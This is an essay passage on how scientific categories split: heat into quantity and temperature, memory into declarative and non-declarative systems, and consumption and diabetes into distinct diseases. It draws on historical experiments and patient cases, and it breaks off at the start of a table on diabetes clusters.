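Black's charge that Boerhaave confused quantity with intensity seems only partly fair. If a cubic foot of gold and a cubic foot of feathers contain equal quantities of fire, then two cubic feet contain twice as much, so Boerhaave did have an extensive quantity. He also had an intensive one, the thermometer reading, which he thought measured the heat in each unit of volume. By Carey's test, this looks more like a false belief about how two quantities are related than a single mixed concept. It suggests that the split happened in two steps. People first separated the amount of heat from its degree, which mixing unequal amounts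 of water is enough to force. They then had to separate the degree from the amount per unit of volume or mass, which required a second substance, as McCarthy's concession about mixtures of one substance implies.

Experiments by the Scottish doctor George Martine supported Black's view. Martine had set equal volumes of water and mercury in front of a fire, expecting the mercury to warm 13 or 14 times more slowly. It warmed almost twice as fast, and it also cooled faster in a stream of cold air. Black explained that the fire heated both liquids at the same rate, but the mercury needed less heat. Martine's figure implies that the ratio of the heat needed by mercury to that needed by water is a little over one half, which is closer than Black's two thirds to the modern value of about 0.45. The error does not affect the argument, since any ratio other than one would refute Boerhaave's rule.

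### Melting ice

Black had already begun to develop, in his lectures at Glasgow in 1757, an argument against one remaining way to keep heat and temperature together. Someone could still have proposed that each substance has its own fixed rate of exchange between the two, so that within water, or within mercury, a given amount of heat always goes with a given number of degrees.

Most people then believed that ice at its melting point needs only a little more heat to become water. Black objected that, if so, a mass of snow would melt within minutes of reaching that point, and the floods would "tear up and sweep away every thing". But snow takes weeks to melt, and people kept ice through the summer in ice-houses. Heat enters the ice all this time, because the ice chills a hand that touches it and cools the surrounding air, which sinks in a steady stream. Yet a thermometer gives the same reading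 in the drops running off the ice as it does against the ice itself.

Black and his students first measured this heat in 1761. In one method they hung equal weights of ice and ice-cold water in a warm room. In Fenby's example, the water warmed by 14°F in an hour and the ice took ten hours to melt. If both took in heat at the same rate, melting the ice took as much heat as warming the same weight of water by 14 × 10 = 140°F.

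Mixing gave a similar answer. When Black put a lump of ice into an equal quantity of water at 176°F, he ended up with water just ready to freeze, at 32°F. The warm water had cooled by 144 degrees, and the ice had melted without getting warmer. When he used boiling water at 212°F, the mixture ended at 50°F. The boiling water had lost 162 degrees, of which 18 went into warming the melted ice from 32°F to 50°F and the other 144 into melting it. According to Fenby, the average of Black's values is within about 2 per cent of the modern value.

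No fixed rate can convert heat into degrees, even for a single substance, because the substance can absorb a large amount of heat while its temperature stays the same. Black called this latent heat because a thermometer does not reveal it. He also found it in boiling water, which stays at one temperature while it absorbs the heat that turns it into steam. If that change needed only a little extra heat, he argued, a whole kettle would explode like gunpowder.

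Black used an experiment of Fahrenheit's to show that water gives up its latent heat when it freezes. Water in a small, undisturbed vessel can cool to 6, 7 or 8 degrees below its freezing point without freezing. If someone then shakes the vessel, feathers of ice shoot through the water, and a thermometer in it rises at once to the freezing point. Black's explanation was that the latent heat released by the forming ice warms the vessel. The old view couldn't explain the warming, because it held that water freezes by losing heat. By Black's figure of 144, about 8/144 of the water, or one part in eighteen, has to freeze to warm the whole vessel by 8 degrees. This fits his report that only a small part of it froze.

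James Watt, then an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, measured the latent heat of steam by condensing a known weight of it in cold water. Fenby also credits him with the first measurements of heat capacity. Watt wanted both figures for his work on the steam engine, so the distinction helped an engineer almost as soon as Black drew it.

### What became of "heat"

Black leaned towards thinking of heat as a substance, but he did not settle what it was, and Fowler points out in *Early Attempts to Understand Heat* that the measurements revealed nothing new about what was flowing. The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier called the substance caloric and listed it among the elements. Others thought that heat was a motion of the particles of bodies. Both sides generally assumed that heat is conserved, an assumption that physicists replaced with the conservation of energy in the mid-nineteenth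 century.

You can warm a cup of water over a fire or by stirring it hard, and the water ends up in the same state either way. There is then no fact about how much of its energy is "heat" and how much is "stirring". Physicists now usually say that the water has internal energy, and keep "heat" for energy moving from a hotter body to a colder one. *Resource Letter TTSM-1* (2014), a guide to research on teaching thermodynamics, includes an article that lists "a system contains heat" among four common errors in science textbooks. By this standard, Carey's two cups of water contain no heat, but her example still works if we replace "heat" with "internal energy".

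Usage does not always follow the rule. In *Heat*, Buyse distinguishes three present-day meanings of the word: hotness in ordinary speech, the part of a body's energy that changes with its temperature, and the transfer of thermal energy from a hotter body to a colder one. One study in *Resource Letter TTSM-1* found that undergraduates also had difficulty with the older distinction between heat energy and temperature, even after taking a chemistry course that covered heat.

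Physicists can also disagree about which modern quantity corresponds to the old stored heat. Fenby remarks that much eighteenth-century writing becomes decidedly modern if one replaces "heat" with "energy". *A Contemporary View on Carnot's Réflexions* (2024) finds a close resemblance between caloric and entropy. Like caloric, entropy is contained in bodies and can pass between them, but unlike caloric it can be generated. Energy is the better match for Black's experiments, because he needed a quantity that stays the same when hot and cold liquids mix, and entropy increases when they do. Entropy fits better in the theory of engines that the French engineer Sadi Carnot published in 1824. Carnot thought that caloric passed through an ideal engine undiminished, which is true of entropy but not of energy, because the engine turns some of the energy into work. So stored heat, one of the two quantities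 that came out of the old notion of heat, later split into energy and entropy.

### Did "temperature" keep its meaning?

An instrument may rank bodies from colder to hotter without showing that the step from 20 to 30 degrees is as large as the step from 80 to 90. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011) argues that Black's work made it possible to distinguish instruments that only rank temperatures from those that measure them. The usual check was to mix equal volumes of hot and cold water and see whether the thermometer showed the midpoint between their starting temperatures. Mercury thermometers passed this test, but thermometers using some other liquids would have failed. The check assumes that the hot water loses as much heat as the cold water gains, so the concept of an amount of heat helped make temperature a measurable quantity.

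In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a scale that did not depend on any particular liquid. He based it on Carnot's ideal engine, which takes in heat at a high temperature and gives out less at a low one. In the version he settled on in 1854, the ratio of the two temperatures is simply the ratio of the two amounts of heat. An ideal engine running between boiling and freezing water takes in about 373 units of heat for every 273 it gives out, and the two temperatures on the modern Kelvin scale are 373 and 273. *Ludwig Boltzmann, Transport Equation and the Second Law* gives the later formulation in terms of entropy *S* and energy *E*:

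1/*T* = ∂*S*/∂*E*

In words, the colder a body is, the more its entropy rises when it receives a little energy.

Philosophers disagree about whether this changed the meaning of "temperature". Paul Feyerabend held that when a new theory redefines a term, its meaning changes. Norsen argues that the meaning of "temperature" stayed the same, both when physicists explained temperature by the motion of molecules and when Boltzmann's account of entropy let them apply the concept where the molecular definition does not work. On his view, a concept means the things it refers to, with all their properties, including those not yet discovered, and a definition is only a summary suited to what people know at the time. *Temperature changes* (2025) instead uses the phrase "conceptual realignment" in its subtitle.

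The answer depends partly on where the history starts. "Temperature" once meant a balance or mixture of opposites such as hot and cold. Even in the 1760s, people reporting the weather tended to write that the liquid in the thermometer had risen to so many degrees, not that the temperature had. Norsen acknowledges the older sense but treats it as a different concept, so for him the relevant history begins with the thermometer. From there, his case is fairly strong. Black's mercury and water settled at the same temperature, and they would also have the same temperature under Thomson's and Boltzmann's definitions. The meaning of "heat" was less stable. Black could write that bodies at the same temperature may contain very different quantities of heat, but physicists no longer define heat as something a body contains.

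## Is memory one thing?

Black separated heat from temperature by finding cases where one changed and the other did not. Psychologists have split memory similarly, but most of their cases come from injuries and diseases. In ordinary speech, people "remember" a phone number they have just heard, a wedding last summer, the capital of France and how to ride a bicycle. Some patients have lost one of these abilities and kept others. Psychologists call this pattern a dissociation and take it as evidence that the abilities depend on different parts of the mind.

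### A patient who could not keep new memories

Henry Molaison, known in the scientific literature as H.M., had had epileptic seizures since the age of ten that drugs did not control. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* recounts that the neurosurgeon William Scoville had noticed fewer seizures in two psychotic women after he removed tissue from the inner side of one temporal lobe. He decided to try the operation on both sides of Molaison's brain. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reported that the removal extended about 8 cm back from the tips of the temporal lobes. It probably destroyed the front two thirds of the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each lobe. The seizures eased, but Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of what happened to him.

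Nineteen months after the operation, the psychologist Brenda Milner tested him and found nothing wrong with his perception, abstract thinking or reasoning. But he scored only 67 on a standard memory scale. When he had to learn pairs of words, he scored zero on the hard pairs and did not improve with practice. Once he turned to a new task, he could not recall the one before it, and he did not recognise a test when Scoville and Milner repeated it. He had also lost some memories from the three years before the operation.

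Scoville and Milner tested nine patients, so their findings don't depend on one patient who may have been unusual in some unknown way. They found a lasting memory impairment whenever the surgery had gone far enough back to damage the hippocampus, and the loss seemed to grow with the amount of hippocampus removed.

Yet H.M. could hold information in mind for about 30 seconds. He could repeat six digits in order and five in reverse, which is within the normal range. Holding a number in mind and remembering it later therefore seemed to be separate abilities.

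### What a dissociation can show

H.M.'s case is a single dissociation, in which a patient loses one ability and keeps another. The standard objection is that the lost ability may just be harder. Davies's *Double Dissociation* repeats the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice's example of an imagined patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Nobody would conclude that people have separate systems for common and rare words. Perhaps remembering something for an hour is likewise harder than remembering it for twenty seconds, so a damaged memory fails at it first.

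A second patient, K.F., made this explanation much less plausible. After a severe head injury, he could repeat only the first of two digits he had just heard, but he learned pairs of words normally. In the 1960s, most psychologists thought new material had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. H.M. fits that model, because he could have lost something that only long-term memory needs. But the model implies that anyone with poor short-term memory will have poor long-term memory too. When Elizabeth Warrington first suggested that K.F. was an exception, Shallice told her this was "theoretically impossible".

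H.M. and K.F. form a double dissociation, meaning each patient kept the ability the other had lost. Suppose that a single capacity supports both repeating digits and learning word pairs, and that having more of it never makes anyone worse at either. H.M. did better than K.F. with digits, so he must have had more of it. But K.F. did better with word pairs, so K.F. must have had more, which is a contradiction. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves the general case by the same steps.

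For the proof to apply, each patient has to outperform the other on one of the tasks. It is not enough that each patient is better at a different task, as these invented scores show:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A, mild damage | 95 | 70 |
| Patient B, severe damage | 20 | 40 |

Patient A does better on Task 1 than on Task 2, and patient B does better on Task 2 than on Task 1, but B does worse than A on both. Damage to a single system, more severe in B than in A, could produce all four scores if performance on Task 1 changes little with mild damage and then drops sharply, while performance on Task 2 declines steadily.

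A double dissociation, in which each of two patients outperforms the other on a different task, can arise without a separate system for each task. Both tasks may use the same two components to different degrees. Shallice also pointed out that one patient may be blind in a patch 15 degrees from the centre of vision but see normally at 9 degrees, while another has the reverse problem. This is a double dissociation, even though the visual field is continuous between those points. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, likewise argued that a single process can produce a double dissociation.

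Davies concludes that psychologists use double dissociations as scientists use other evidence, to support whichever theory explains them best. The usual explanation also assumes that healthy minds all have the same components and that brain damage removes components without creating new ones. Evidence from the patients alone cannot confirm either assumption.

### Skills without recollection

H.M. could still learn some things. In mirror drawing, a person traces a shape while seeing it only in a mirror, which is awkward at first. Milner found that H.M. improved with practice over several days, although he did not remember having done the task before. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* adds that he learned the layout of his house by walking through it daily. Knowing a layout seems less like a skill, which suggests that his memory loss was not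 quite as clear-cut as short summaries imply.

In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire reported that amnesic patients could learn to read mirror-reversed words and retain the skill. Mirror reading needs little movement, so a special sparing of motor skills could not explain the patients' success. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian's *Is memory a natural kind?* (2011) quotes Cohen and Squire's explanation, which contrasts skills governed by "rules or procedures" with memory for specific data. Cohen and Squire compared this with the philosophers' distinction between knowing how and knowing that.

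But this was another single dissociation. Skills might survive amnesia because they demand less of memory. To look for patients with the opposite problem, Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996) compared people with amnesia to people with Parkinson's disease, which damages a deeper structure called the striatum.

They used a game in which players forecast rain or sunshine from tarot cards. *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?* describes the design. Each trial shows one, two or three of four cards, which allows 14 combinations. When it appears, one card goes with rain 75 per cent of the time, and another goes with sunshine 75 per cent of the time. The other two are weaker guides, each going with one outcome 57 per cent of the time. Players see the correct answer after each forecast. Even a player who always follows a strong card will be wrong on a quarter of the trials that show it,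 so remembering a particular trial helps little, and players have to learn the odds gradually.

The amnesic patients learned the forecasting task normally but remembered little about it. The Parkinson's patients learned it poorly, but *Paired-Associate and Feedback-Based Weather Prediction Tasks Support Multiple Category Learning Systems* reports that they remembered its features well. Because each group outperformed the other on one of these measures, a difference in difficulty cannot explain both results.

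Later researchers have questioned how people normally play this game. *Effect of emotion on hippocampal-dependent associative binding* says that amnesic patients perform normally for at least the first 50 trials, so healthy players may draw on conscious memory later. *Asking the right questions* argues more generally that patients can show that one system is able to do a task alone, but not that it does so in people who have both. These doubts are a serious problem for using the game as a pure test of habit learning, but less so for the case for splitting memory, which requires only that learning the odds and recalling the game can occur separately.

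### The resulting taxonomy

Squire's classification divides long-term memory into declarative memory, which people can consciously recall and usually put into words, and several non-declarative kinds, which show only in behavior. Each kind relies mainly on its own brain areas.

| Kind of long-term memory | Example | Main brain areas |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative | the capital of France; last summer's wedding | medial temporal lobe, diencephalon |
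| Skills and habits | mirror reading | striatum |
| Priming and perceptual learning | recognising a word faster after seeing it recently | neocortex |
| Emotional conditioning | fearing a tone that used to precede a shock | amygdala |
| Conditioned movements | blinking at a tone that used to precede a puff of air | cerebellum |
| Non-associative learning | ceasing to notice a ticking clock | reflex pathways |

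This table does not include short-term memory, which researchers now more often discuss as working memory, the ability to hold and use information for the moment. The cases of H.M. and K.F. support a boundary between working and long-term memory, as do other amnesic patients who recalled short words normally after delays of up to 12 seconds. But *Evolving perspectives of medial temporal memory function* treats the view that the hippocampus plays little part in working memory as a historical position, so the two kinds of memory may share more of the brain than the early cases suggested.

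"Non-declarative" resembles the child's "not alive", since both group things by what they lack. The psychologists Daniel Schacter and Endel Tulving described it as a heading for a collection of functions, whereas they regarded declarative memory as a specific system.

Tulving had divided declarative memory into episodic and semantic memory in 1972. Episodic memory is memory of events in one's own past, such as a particular wedding, and often comes with a sense of reliving them. Semantic memory is general knowledge that people can recall without remembering where or when they learned it. *The history of episodic memory* traces the distinction to earlier philosophers, including Henri Bergson and Bertrand Russell, whom Tulving acknowledged.

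The best-known patient here is K.C., who suffered a brain injury in a motorcycle accident in 1981. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, he could not re-experience events from any part of his life, but he kept much of what he had known about the world and about himself. He had stored memories of both facts and events before the accident, so an inability to store new ones cannot explain the difference.

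Two diseases together also seem to show a double dissociation. Alzheimer's disease typically impairs memory for events early on and leaves general knowledge intact until later. In semantic dementia, which begins at the front of the temporal lobes, patients lose general knowledge first, while their memory for events appears relatively spared.

### Do the kinds have anything in common?

Memory could have several systems and still be a single natural kind, as dogs and dingoes are different but belong to one species. Michaelian argues that it is not. He proposes three questions for deciding whether two systems belong to one kind of memory:

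1. Do they perform a common information-processing task?
2. Do they follow a similar procedure to perform it?
3. Does the brain carry out that procedure in a similar way?

A computer's memory and a person's fail this test. For one thing, human memory has to solve the problem of what to forget, and nobody can predict from studying a hard disk how a person's memories will become distorted. Michaelian thinks episodic and semantic memory pass. Both make information from the past available again, and much of the machinery is similar, so he counts declarative memory, which includes both, as a kind.

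Michaelian thinks declarative and non-declarative memory fail at the first question, because most non-declarative memory does not process information at all. When someone learns to blink at a tone, experience has changed a reflex pathway, and that change is enough to explain the blink. Saying that the pathway "stores information" about the tone adds nothing to the explanation. By contrast, someone who goes out without a sweater because it has been warm all week has reasoned from a memory, and we can't explain their choice without mentioning what they remembered. Michaelian makes an exception for priming, which helps people recognise words and objects, and classifies it as cognitive in his own taxonomy.

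This argument doesn't establish its conclusion. A neuroscientist could in principle describe the neural causes of leaving the sweater behind too, so having a neural explanation doesn't rule out stored information. Michaelian acknowledges this worry and replies that only stored content can explain how a memory enters into reasoning. That shows an important difference in how people can use the two kinds of memory, but it doesn't show that a changed reflex carries no information about the past.

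The case for splitting memory doesn't depend on this claim. Amnesia affects the learning of new facts and new events in similar ways but largely spares the learning of skills, so findings about memory for facts and events are a poor guide to memory for skills, and vice versa. Michaelian himself treats supporting generalizations across its members as a mark of a natural kind, and he suggests that "memory" may be like "jade", which names two different minerals.

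One objection is that all the systems change the brain in similar ways, chiefly by strengthening connections between neurons and adding new connections. Michaelian replies that neurons can change in only a limited number of ways, and that similar cells can make up very different systems. Both points seem right. A biochemist who studies how connections strengthen in a reflex may well learn something about the same process in the hippocampus, just as a carver who has worked with one kind of jade learns something about how tough the other is. The shared mechanism supports predictions about cells, but not about which abilities a patient will lose.

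Another objection is that people are good at noticing natural kinds, and they have settled on one word for memory. But ordinary speakers already distinguish remembering how from remembering that, so they draw at least part of the distinction despite having one word. Similarly, the Chinese traders knew that two stones differed before any chemist tested them.

Stanley Klein would instead narrow the word "memory" to episodic memory, because only it involves awareness of oneself in the past. In *Opening the doors of memory* (2015), Michaelian objects that this excludes too much. He considers an intermediate view, broader than Klein's but narrower than the standard view, which counts skills as memory too. The two disagree about which of H.M.'s abilities should be called memory, not about whether he could learn skills without remembering that he had learned them.

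### Facts, events and imagined scenes

The division between episodic and semantic memory is more doubtful. Tulving proposed it in 1972 as a "pretheoretical" first step, as *Beyond the episodic–semantic continuum* points out, but it became standard in textbooks. The content of a memory doesn't determine whether it is episodic or semantic. Semantic memory can include dated events, such as Columbus sailing in 1492, and even events in a person's own life, such as an early childhood accident they know about only because relatives have told them the story so often.

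Gentry and Buckner (2024) argue in *Transitional gradation and the distinction between episodic and semantic memory* that intermediate cases are a normal product of how memory works. As memories of events stabilize in the brain or people repeat an experience, the details of particular occasions fade and general knowledge remains. Someone may remember what family holiday dinners were like, with some feeling of having been there, without recalling any one of them. General knowledge also helps build memories of events. In *A Toaster in the Bathroom*, Zoellner, Heinen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a person who cannot recall last Wednesday's breakfast but confidently picks the foods they usually eat.

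Borderline cases alone would not abolish the distinction. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look almost the same, but they are separate species because different developmental mechanisms produce their appearance. A defender of Tulving can say that different mechanisms likewise underlie episodic and semantic memory. Sen Cheng and Markus Werning, for example, treat episodic memory as a natural kind unified by a neural mechanism that codes sequences of events. In *Is Episodic Memory a Natural Kind?*, Andonovski (2018) thinks this proposal faces serious and perhaps insurmountable difficulties. Gentry and Buckner argue that the mechanisms grade into each other too. They add that patients who supposedly lost only one kind of memory often have subtle problems with the other. As with Shallice's blind patches, damage near opposite ends of a continuum could produce a double dissociation without any boundary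 in between.

Tibon, Greve and colleagues (2026), in *Neural activations and representations during episodic versus semantic memory retrieval*, looked for the boundary between episodic and semantic memory in healthy people. They scanned 40 volunteers and analysed data from 36. In one task, volunteers saw a company's logo and tried to recall the company's real name. In the other, they saw a logo they had earlier studied with the name of a different brand, and tried to recall that pairing. This made the two tasks much more alike than the usual tests of facts and events. The team compared successful with failed attempts within each task, and expected success to engage a semantic network more in the first task and an episodic network more in the second.

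It did not. The activity levels were about 13 times more probable if there was no such difference than if there was one, and the finer patterns of activity were about 23 times more probable. Of the 120 pairs of smaller regions the team compared, only two clearly differed in the predicted way.

These results do not invalidate the evidence from patients. Tibon and colleagues scanned people only during recall, so the brain might still store facts and events differently, and brain scans may miss brief differences. Some evidence from healthy people also points the other way. *The left posterior angular gyrus is engaged by autobiographical recall* found that this region was strongly active when volunteers recalled events from their own lives, but not when they retrieved knowledge about objects. But recalling a day in one's life differs in many ways from recalling a pairing of a logo and a name,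 including how much detail there is to recover. Tibon and colleagues criticize the patient studies on similar grounds. One influential study of Alzheimer's patients tested episodic memory with stories, faces and a complex drawing, but semantic memory with tasks such as naming pictures and sorting them.

K.C. lost the ability to imagine personal events as well as the ability to relive them, which suggests that both may depend on a system for constructing scenes. If so, episodic memory might belong with imagining the future as much as with knowing facts, and splitting memory would also mean grouping part of it with imagination. Some philosophers, including Michaelian in later work, now treat remembering as a form of imagining the past, while others insist that it requires a causal link to the original experience. K.C.'s case is limited evidence for a shared system because his injuries were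 widespread, and Davies notes that damage can impair two separate abilities together only because they depend on neighbouring tissue.

Other researchers classify memory by the processing involved. Gentry and Buckner propose that the hippocampus and nearby regions order things along a dimension, which lets people find another route when a road is closed and move through past events in time. This would group episodic memory with navigation. In work that Michaelian discusses, Daw and colleagues instead distinguish habits, which rely on a stored value for an action, from planning, which works out an action's likely consequences. Someone who no longer likes biscuits but still reaches for the tin is acting on the stored value. This distinction is fairly close to the one between non-declarative and declarative memory, although Daw and colleagues reached it from a theory of learning rather than from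 studies of amnesia.

The proposals to redraw episodic and semantic memory mostly leave that broader division alone. Gentry and Buckner would replace the two with a continuous life cycle of memories, and the multidimensional model places memories along several scales, such as specific to general and personal to shared. Both could still group remembering last summer's wedding with knowing the capital of France, and keep the skill of mirror reading separate. Michaelian reports that memory researchers accept the distinction between declarative and non-declarative memory almost universally, and the evidence from patients is a good reason to accept it. He leaves open where priming belongs and whether the non-declarative kinds have enough in common to count as a single kind.

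## What became of consumption, and how many diseases is diabetes?

Putnam suspected that cases of some diseases have nothing in common but a cluster of symptoms. Consumption was originally a name for coughing, fever and wasting, and diabetes for passing far too much urine. Doctors later redefined both illnesses by the damage they found in dead bodies, or by the cause or mechanism behind the symptoms. The new definitions separated some patients with similar symptoms and grouped together some with different ones. Under them, people who felt perfectly well could also count as ill.

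### From wasting to tubercles

Learned physicians called consumption *phthisis*, from the Greek for wasting. Gill says in *Consumption* (1891) that ancient physicians used the name for any chest disease in which pus collected. By the eighteenth century, doctors were trying to identify a "genuine" phthisis by its outward signs. A Dr Simmons proposed white teeth. A 1782 review of Dr Reid's *An Essay on the Nature and Cure of the Phthisis Pulmonalis* reports Reid's objection that he had very rarely seen them, and replies that a sign can deserve attention even if few patients have it. That is true if people without the disease never have the sign, but doctors needed some other way of knowing who had the disease to check this.

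In autopsies of people who died of phthisis, or consumption, anatomists found small nodules, called tubercles, in the lungs. According to McLaughlin's *Etiology of Tubercular Disease* (1885), Sylvius took these nodules for enlarged glands. Manget compared them to millet seeds and also found them in the liver, spleen and kidneys. Matthew Baillie distinguished them from glands and taught that they soften and leave cavities in the lung.

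In 1810 the French physician Gaspard Laurent Bayle divided phthisis into six kinds: tubercular, granular, cancerous, melanotic (with black deposits), calculous (with stony ones) and ulcerous. René Laennec, the inventor of the stethoscope, thought instead that tubercles in the lungs were the cause and essence of phthisis. According to a notice in *Book Reviews*, the Paris physician Pierre Louis sided with Laennec after a large series of autopsies.

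Bayle added subcategories to phthisis, much as breeds subdivide dogs. Laennec split it, because he thought a patient wasting away from lung cancer did not have phthisis at all. This part of their disagreement was largely about the word, since both knew that a cancerous lung differs from a tubercular one. *Phthisis Pulmonalis* sides with Laennec, but still recognizes several varieties of consumption and only one species of pulmonary phthisis.

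Bayle and Laennec disagreed more substantially about granular phthisis. Bayle thought its small, hard, shining granules marked a separate kind of phthisis, whereas Laennec thought they were tubercles at an early stage. Laennec and his successors also rejected an older distinction because it gave two names to the early and late stages of one disease. The writer Baumes had described two wasting diseases of the chest and hoped to tell them apart by whether patients coughed up pus or mucus. *A History of the Improvements Which Practical Medicine Has Derived from Auscultation* explains that one always precedes the other, because lungs ulcerate when their tubercles soften.

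Louis reported that every patient who died of phthisis at the Charité hospital had tubercles in the lungs. This supports Laennec's view only if Louis first identified the disease by its symptoms, since anyone who defines phthisis by tubercles will find them in every case. Another physician, Broussais, said he had often seen phthisis without tubercles, but by Laennec's definition those patients had some other disease.

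Tubercles also turned up in people who had not seemed consumptive. Of 358 patients who died during Louis's research, 127 died of phthisis, and another 40 had tubercles but died of other diseases. Physicians called such cases latent phthisis. *Latent Tuberculosis* recounts that Louis believed the latent disease must have killed the patient, while Laennec described patients who had died of an unrelated acute illness. Both accounts required a definition of phthisis that did not depend on visible wasting.

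### What the bacillus separated and joined

By the 1860s, the definition by lesion also had problems. Boisseau complained in *Tuberculosis and Pulmonary Phthisis* (1868) that the standard books derived everything from the tubercle, yet listed causes that were "most incongruous and often very insignificant". Pathologists also disagreed about whether the cheesy matter in many consumptive lungs came from tubercles or from a separate kind of pneumonia. If it came from pneumonia, phthisis would have to split again.

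In 1865 the French army doctor Jean-Antoine Villemin reported that rabbits had developed tubercles after he put material from human tubercles under their skin. The experiment would show little about consumption if any foreign matter could do the same. Opponents, including Virchow in Germany, ran many animal experiments to find evidence against him. *History of the Pathology of Tuberculous Pulmonary Phthisis, from Laennec to Koch* reports that a commission of the French Academy of Sciences tested his experiments and confirmed his conclusions. It calls Villemin, not Robert Koch, the true discoverer of the disease's parasitic origin. This gives Koch too little credit. Villemin had shown that something in tubercles transmits the disease, but in 1882 Koch identified it as a rod-shaped bacillus, grew it outside the body and gave animals the disease with his cultures.

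Doctors could now ask whether a wasting patient had the bacillus. Patients who had only lung cancer did not, and neither did miners and stonecutters whose lung scars came only from dust. Silica dust makes people more vulnerable to tuberculosis, so a miner could easily have both diseases, which must have made the two hard to tell apart at the bedside.

The same test joined illnesses that nobody would have grouped by their symptoms. Scrofula, a swelling of the glands in the neck, looks nothing like a lung disease, but Koch found the bacillus there too. Not all scrofula is tuberculosis, since related bacteria cause some of the same swellings. Researchers also found the bacillus in some diseased joints and spines and in a disfiguring skin disease. Johne's *History of Tuberculosis, with a Special Consideration of Tuberculosis in Cattle* (1884) already discussed the disease in people and cattle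 together. Consumption was therefore both split and merged. Doctors divided its patients among several diseases and classed the largest group with people who had never coughed.

### Sweet urine and tasteless urine

The word "diabetes" goes back to Demetrius of Apameia, who used it in the second or first century BC for patients who passed water "like a siphon". *Changing the name of diabetes insipidus* (Arima, Cheetham and colleagues, 2022) traces how the category split. In 1674 the English physician Thomas Willis published the first documented report that diabetic urine is sweet. The Scottish physician William Cullen later added the Latin *mellitus*, "sweet", to distinguish these patients from those whose urine was not sweet. In 1794 Johann Peter Frank named the other condition diabetes insipidus, from the Latin for "tasteless". Chemical tests eventually replaced tasting. In the copper test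 that Karl Trommer devised in 1841, sugar turns a blue solution green, yellow and finally brown or red (IBMS, *History of diabetes mellitus from tasting to testing*).

Diabetes mellitus and diabetes insipidus have almost nothing in common except excessive urination. In diabetes mellitus, sugar passes from the blood into the urine and draws water with it. In diabetes insipidus, either the body makes too little vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water, or the kidneys do not respond to it.

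Specialists had understood this for decades, but other doctors and nurses still confused the two. Arima and colleagues report that hospital staff withheld desmopressin, which replaces vasopressin, from several patients with diabetes insipidus, some of whom died. In a survey of more than a thousand patients with the deficient form, 87 per cent thought poor understanding of the disease had affected their care. For example, staff had repeatedly measured their blood sugar or prescribed drugs for diabetes mellitus. About 85 per cent wanted a new name.

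In 2022 an international working group proposed replacing the name "diabetes insipidus" with "arginine vasopressin deficiency" and "arginine vasopressin resistance", and planned to keep the old name in brackets for several years. Scientists had already distinguished diabetes insipidus from diabetes mellitus, but that was not enough to protect patients while both diseases were called diabetes.

### Himsworth's test

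Diabetes mellitus split in a similar way, between people who lack the hormone insulin and people who respond poorly to it. Himsworth (1939), in *The mechanism of diabetes mellitus*, recalled that until some time after insulin was discovered in the early 1920s, doctors assumed that all diabetes came from too little of it. But insulin worked much better in some patients than in others. Étienne Lancereaux had already described a separate "lean diabetes" in 1880, and Falta and Boller described insulin-resistant diabetes in 1931.

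The London physician Harold Himsworth tested for the difference by giving patients glucose and insulin at the same time, as he reported in *Diabetes mellitus. Its differentiation into insulin-sensitive and insulin-insensitive types* (1936). Glucose alone would have raised blood sugar in any diabetic without revealing why. If a patient's only problem was a lack of insulin, the injected insulin should have kept blood sugar from rising much. It did so in the patients he called insulin-sensitive, while in the others blood sugar still rose steeply. *Measurement of insulin action* (2011) credits this as the first test of insulin sensitivity.

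Other researchers of the period used a somewhat different test and sorted patients in much the same way. Their resistant patients were usually older and often obese, while the sensitive ones were usually younger, often thin and more prone to coma. But these researchers disagreed with Himsworth about treatment. He concluded that sensitive patients tolerated a high-carbohydrate diet better, whereas they had found that the diet improved tolerance only in resistant patients.

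Himsworth thought that insensitive patients lacked an unknown factor that makes tissues respond to insulin, but *The insulin centennial* describes several causes of severe insulin resistance, including antibodies that attack the insulin receptor and mutations in the receptor itself. The distinction between sensitive and insensitive patients did not depend on his explanation. In 1949, according to *The WCIRDC 2023*, Joseph Bornstein developed a way to measure insulin in blood, and he and R. D. Lawrence confirmed that some patients have available insulin and others do not.

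### Type 1, type 2 and single genes

Doctors now define type 1 diabetes by its cause, which is the immune system destroying beta cells, the cells in the pancreas that make insulin. Antibodies in the blood usually reveal the attack. In type 2, the body typically responds poorly to insulin and the beta cells fail to make up for it. Type 2 patients often have both of Himsworth's problems to some degree, so his two groups do not exactly match the modern types.

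Defining diabetes by its cause has produced a modern counterpart of latent phthisis. A person with two or more of these antibodies and normal blood sugar already counts as having stage 1 of type 1 diabetes, though by the old definition they don't have diabetes. About 44 per cent of such people develop symptoms within five years.

Other patients are hard to classify. Between 5 and 10 per cent of adults with type 1 have no detectable antibodies. For patients on insulin, doctors can measure C-peptide, a fragment that beta cells release along with insulin. A level below 200 picomoles per litre suggests type 1, a level above 600 suggests type 2, and anything between is indeterminate. Some specialists give slow autoimmune diabetes in adults its own name, while others count it as type 1. Doctors often have to guess. *Early-Onset Diabetes in Lahore and Kasur Districts of Punjab*, published in October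 2026, found 66 people whose doctors had diagnosed type 1 but were treating them with tablets alone. Since people with type 1 normally need insulin to survive, many of these diagnoses were probably wrong.

Single-gene forms are much clearer. A change in one gene is enough to cause diabetes, often in several generations of a family. People with changes in the glucokinase gene have slightly raised blood sugar all their lives and usually need no treatment. In some other forms, tablets that make beta cells release insulin work so well that patients can stop injecting insulin. A genetic test can therefore change a patient's treatment immediately.

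### Five clusters or a few measurements?

Most people with diabetes have type 2, and they vary a great deal. In 2018 Emma Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to divide adult diabetes by using a computer to group similar patients. As *Rates of diabetic retinopathy among cluster analysis—identified type 2 diabetic mellitus subgroups* describes, they used data from 8,980 newly diagnosed patients in southern Sweden and six variables: age at diagnosis, body mass index (BMI), HbA1c (a measure of recent blood sugar), one type of antibody, and estimates of beta-cell function and insulin resistance. They found five clusters.

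| Cluster | Main features | Course |
|---|---|---|
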